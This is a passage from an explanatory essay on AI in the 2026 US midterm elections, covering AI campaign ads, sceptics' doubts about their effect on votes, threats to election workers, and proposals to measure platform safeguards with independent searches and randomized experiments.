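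Election officials were calmer. Just before the vote, Jessica Huseman, the editorial director of the election news site Votebeat, said officials were "confident the system will hold" despite an "unprecedented environment" of federal demands on the states, with the Justice Department planning to send 1,000 monitors, more than double the number in 2022. Both the officials and those warning about AI could be right, because the officials were confident about how ballots would be cast and counted, while most of the AI warnings were about what voters believed.

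By late November, Democrats were evidently preparing to take over both chambers despite disputes over the count, but their victory is weak evidence of how AI affected the election. Republicans paid for nearly all of the ads and lost, but the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. Without the ads, it might have lost a few more seats or a few fewer.

Researchers such as Bode and Groome were cautious after the vote. The clearest post-election figure, the $187 million, measures what campaigns bought rather than its effect on voters.

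### Whether the danger is overstated

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, from the experience of one mayoral campaign, that AI-made videos mainly excite online influencers who already like the candidate. That can bring in donations and followers from across the country, but a mayoral candidate has to win votes in one city. The article describes the argument as partly speculation, but it fits the weak response to the Iranian operation's comments.

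Most people who worry about AI in elections would say that changed votes are the wrong measure, or at least not the only one. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' concern that voters would doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. Ridout expected some voters to decide "I'm not going to believe anything", and some candidates to spend their time rebutting fakes instead of explaining their plans. Talarico's warehouse ad, in which he denied being a member of the Chinese Communist Party, is a small example.

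False claims about elections can also harm election workers. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of such claims, and that AI is part of the problem. A clerk could resign after a threat even if every voter in her county dismissed the claim that prompted it, and a poll of voters would not show that loss.

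Researchers also see only a small part of the material. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* compared several attempts to collect AI-made political content before the 2024 election. Brookings' own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples. A Purdue University collection that included posts by ordinary users held just under 500, going back to 2017. Brookings called even that collection "nowhere near representative". Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal company documents, told Xinhua that a propagandist can tweak each copy of a post until some get past moderation. These changes also make it harder for researchers to match the copies with the original.

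Counts of ads and posts also leave out chatbots' answers to people's questions. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, which Xinhua cites, found that only 1 percent of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. But one in five voters planned to use it to look into a race, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, director of the Center for Campaign Innovation, a group on the right that published research on which sources AI models cite. On the left, Run for Something launched a tool that tracks the models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them.

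The sceptics are more convincing about votes, because nobody in this dispute has shown that AI-made content changed the result of a race in 2026. The evidence on distrust and intimidation is thinner. Several of the harms are plausible, but being unable to measure a harm is a poor reason to assume it is large.

### What a quiet election would not show

If no fake notice about a polling place had spread widely on November 3, that alone would not show that the companies' safeguards worked. The companies might have caught every attempt. But perhaps few people tried, or the fakes circulated in private chats where no researcher could see them, or voters saw them and checked with the county.

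The same problem arose in the 2024 election. According to PolitiFact, sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns, and the federal Election Assistance Commission had published a toolkit for officials. The expected flood of AI-generated misinformation did not come, which could mean either that these measures worked or that they were never needed.

Comparing two independent searches can show how much a company misses. In an invented example, a platform finds 20 foreign influence campaigns and an outside team, working separately with the same data, finds 15. If 10 appear on both lists, the platform found two-thirds of the campaigns the outside team found. If it also found about two-thirds of all campaigns, the total is about 30, and the two searches together found 25 and missed about five. If only three campaigns appear on both lists, the platform's share is about one in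 five, the total is about 100, and about 68 remain undiscovered. The estimated total will be too low if the two teams share tips or if some campaigns are hard for anyone to find.

That would measure whether a company catches the material. Measuring whether catching it affects voters requires comparing people who had the safeguard with similar people who did not, and the most reliable way to do that is to assign the safeguard at random.

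Facebook took part in a similar experiment on the day of the 2010 midterms. It showed nearly all of its adult American users a reminder to vote that included pictures of friends who said they had voted. Other users, chosen at random, got a plain reminder or none. Robert Bond and colleagues checked a sample of users against public voting records and reported the results in *Nature* in 2012. The reminder with friends' pictures raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points compared with no reminder, while the plain one made no detectable difference.

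If about half of the users vote, a researcher needs roughly 245,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.4 percentage points at the usual standard of significance. A large platform can reach that many people in an afternoon, while a university would struggle to recruit them.

A company could test a new safeguard by randomising which counties receive it. For example, it could show the county's official polling-place link at the top of the feed in some counties and only in the help pages in others. It should keep existing protections, such as removing false polling dates, in place for everyone. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group went to the wrong polling place or had to cast a provisional ballot. Several states hold elections in 2027, early enough for a company to try this before the next presidential race.
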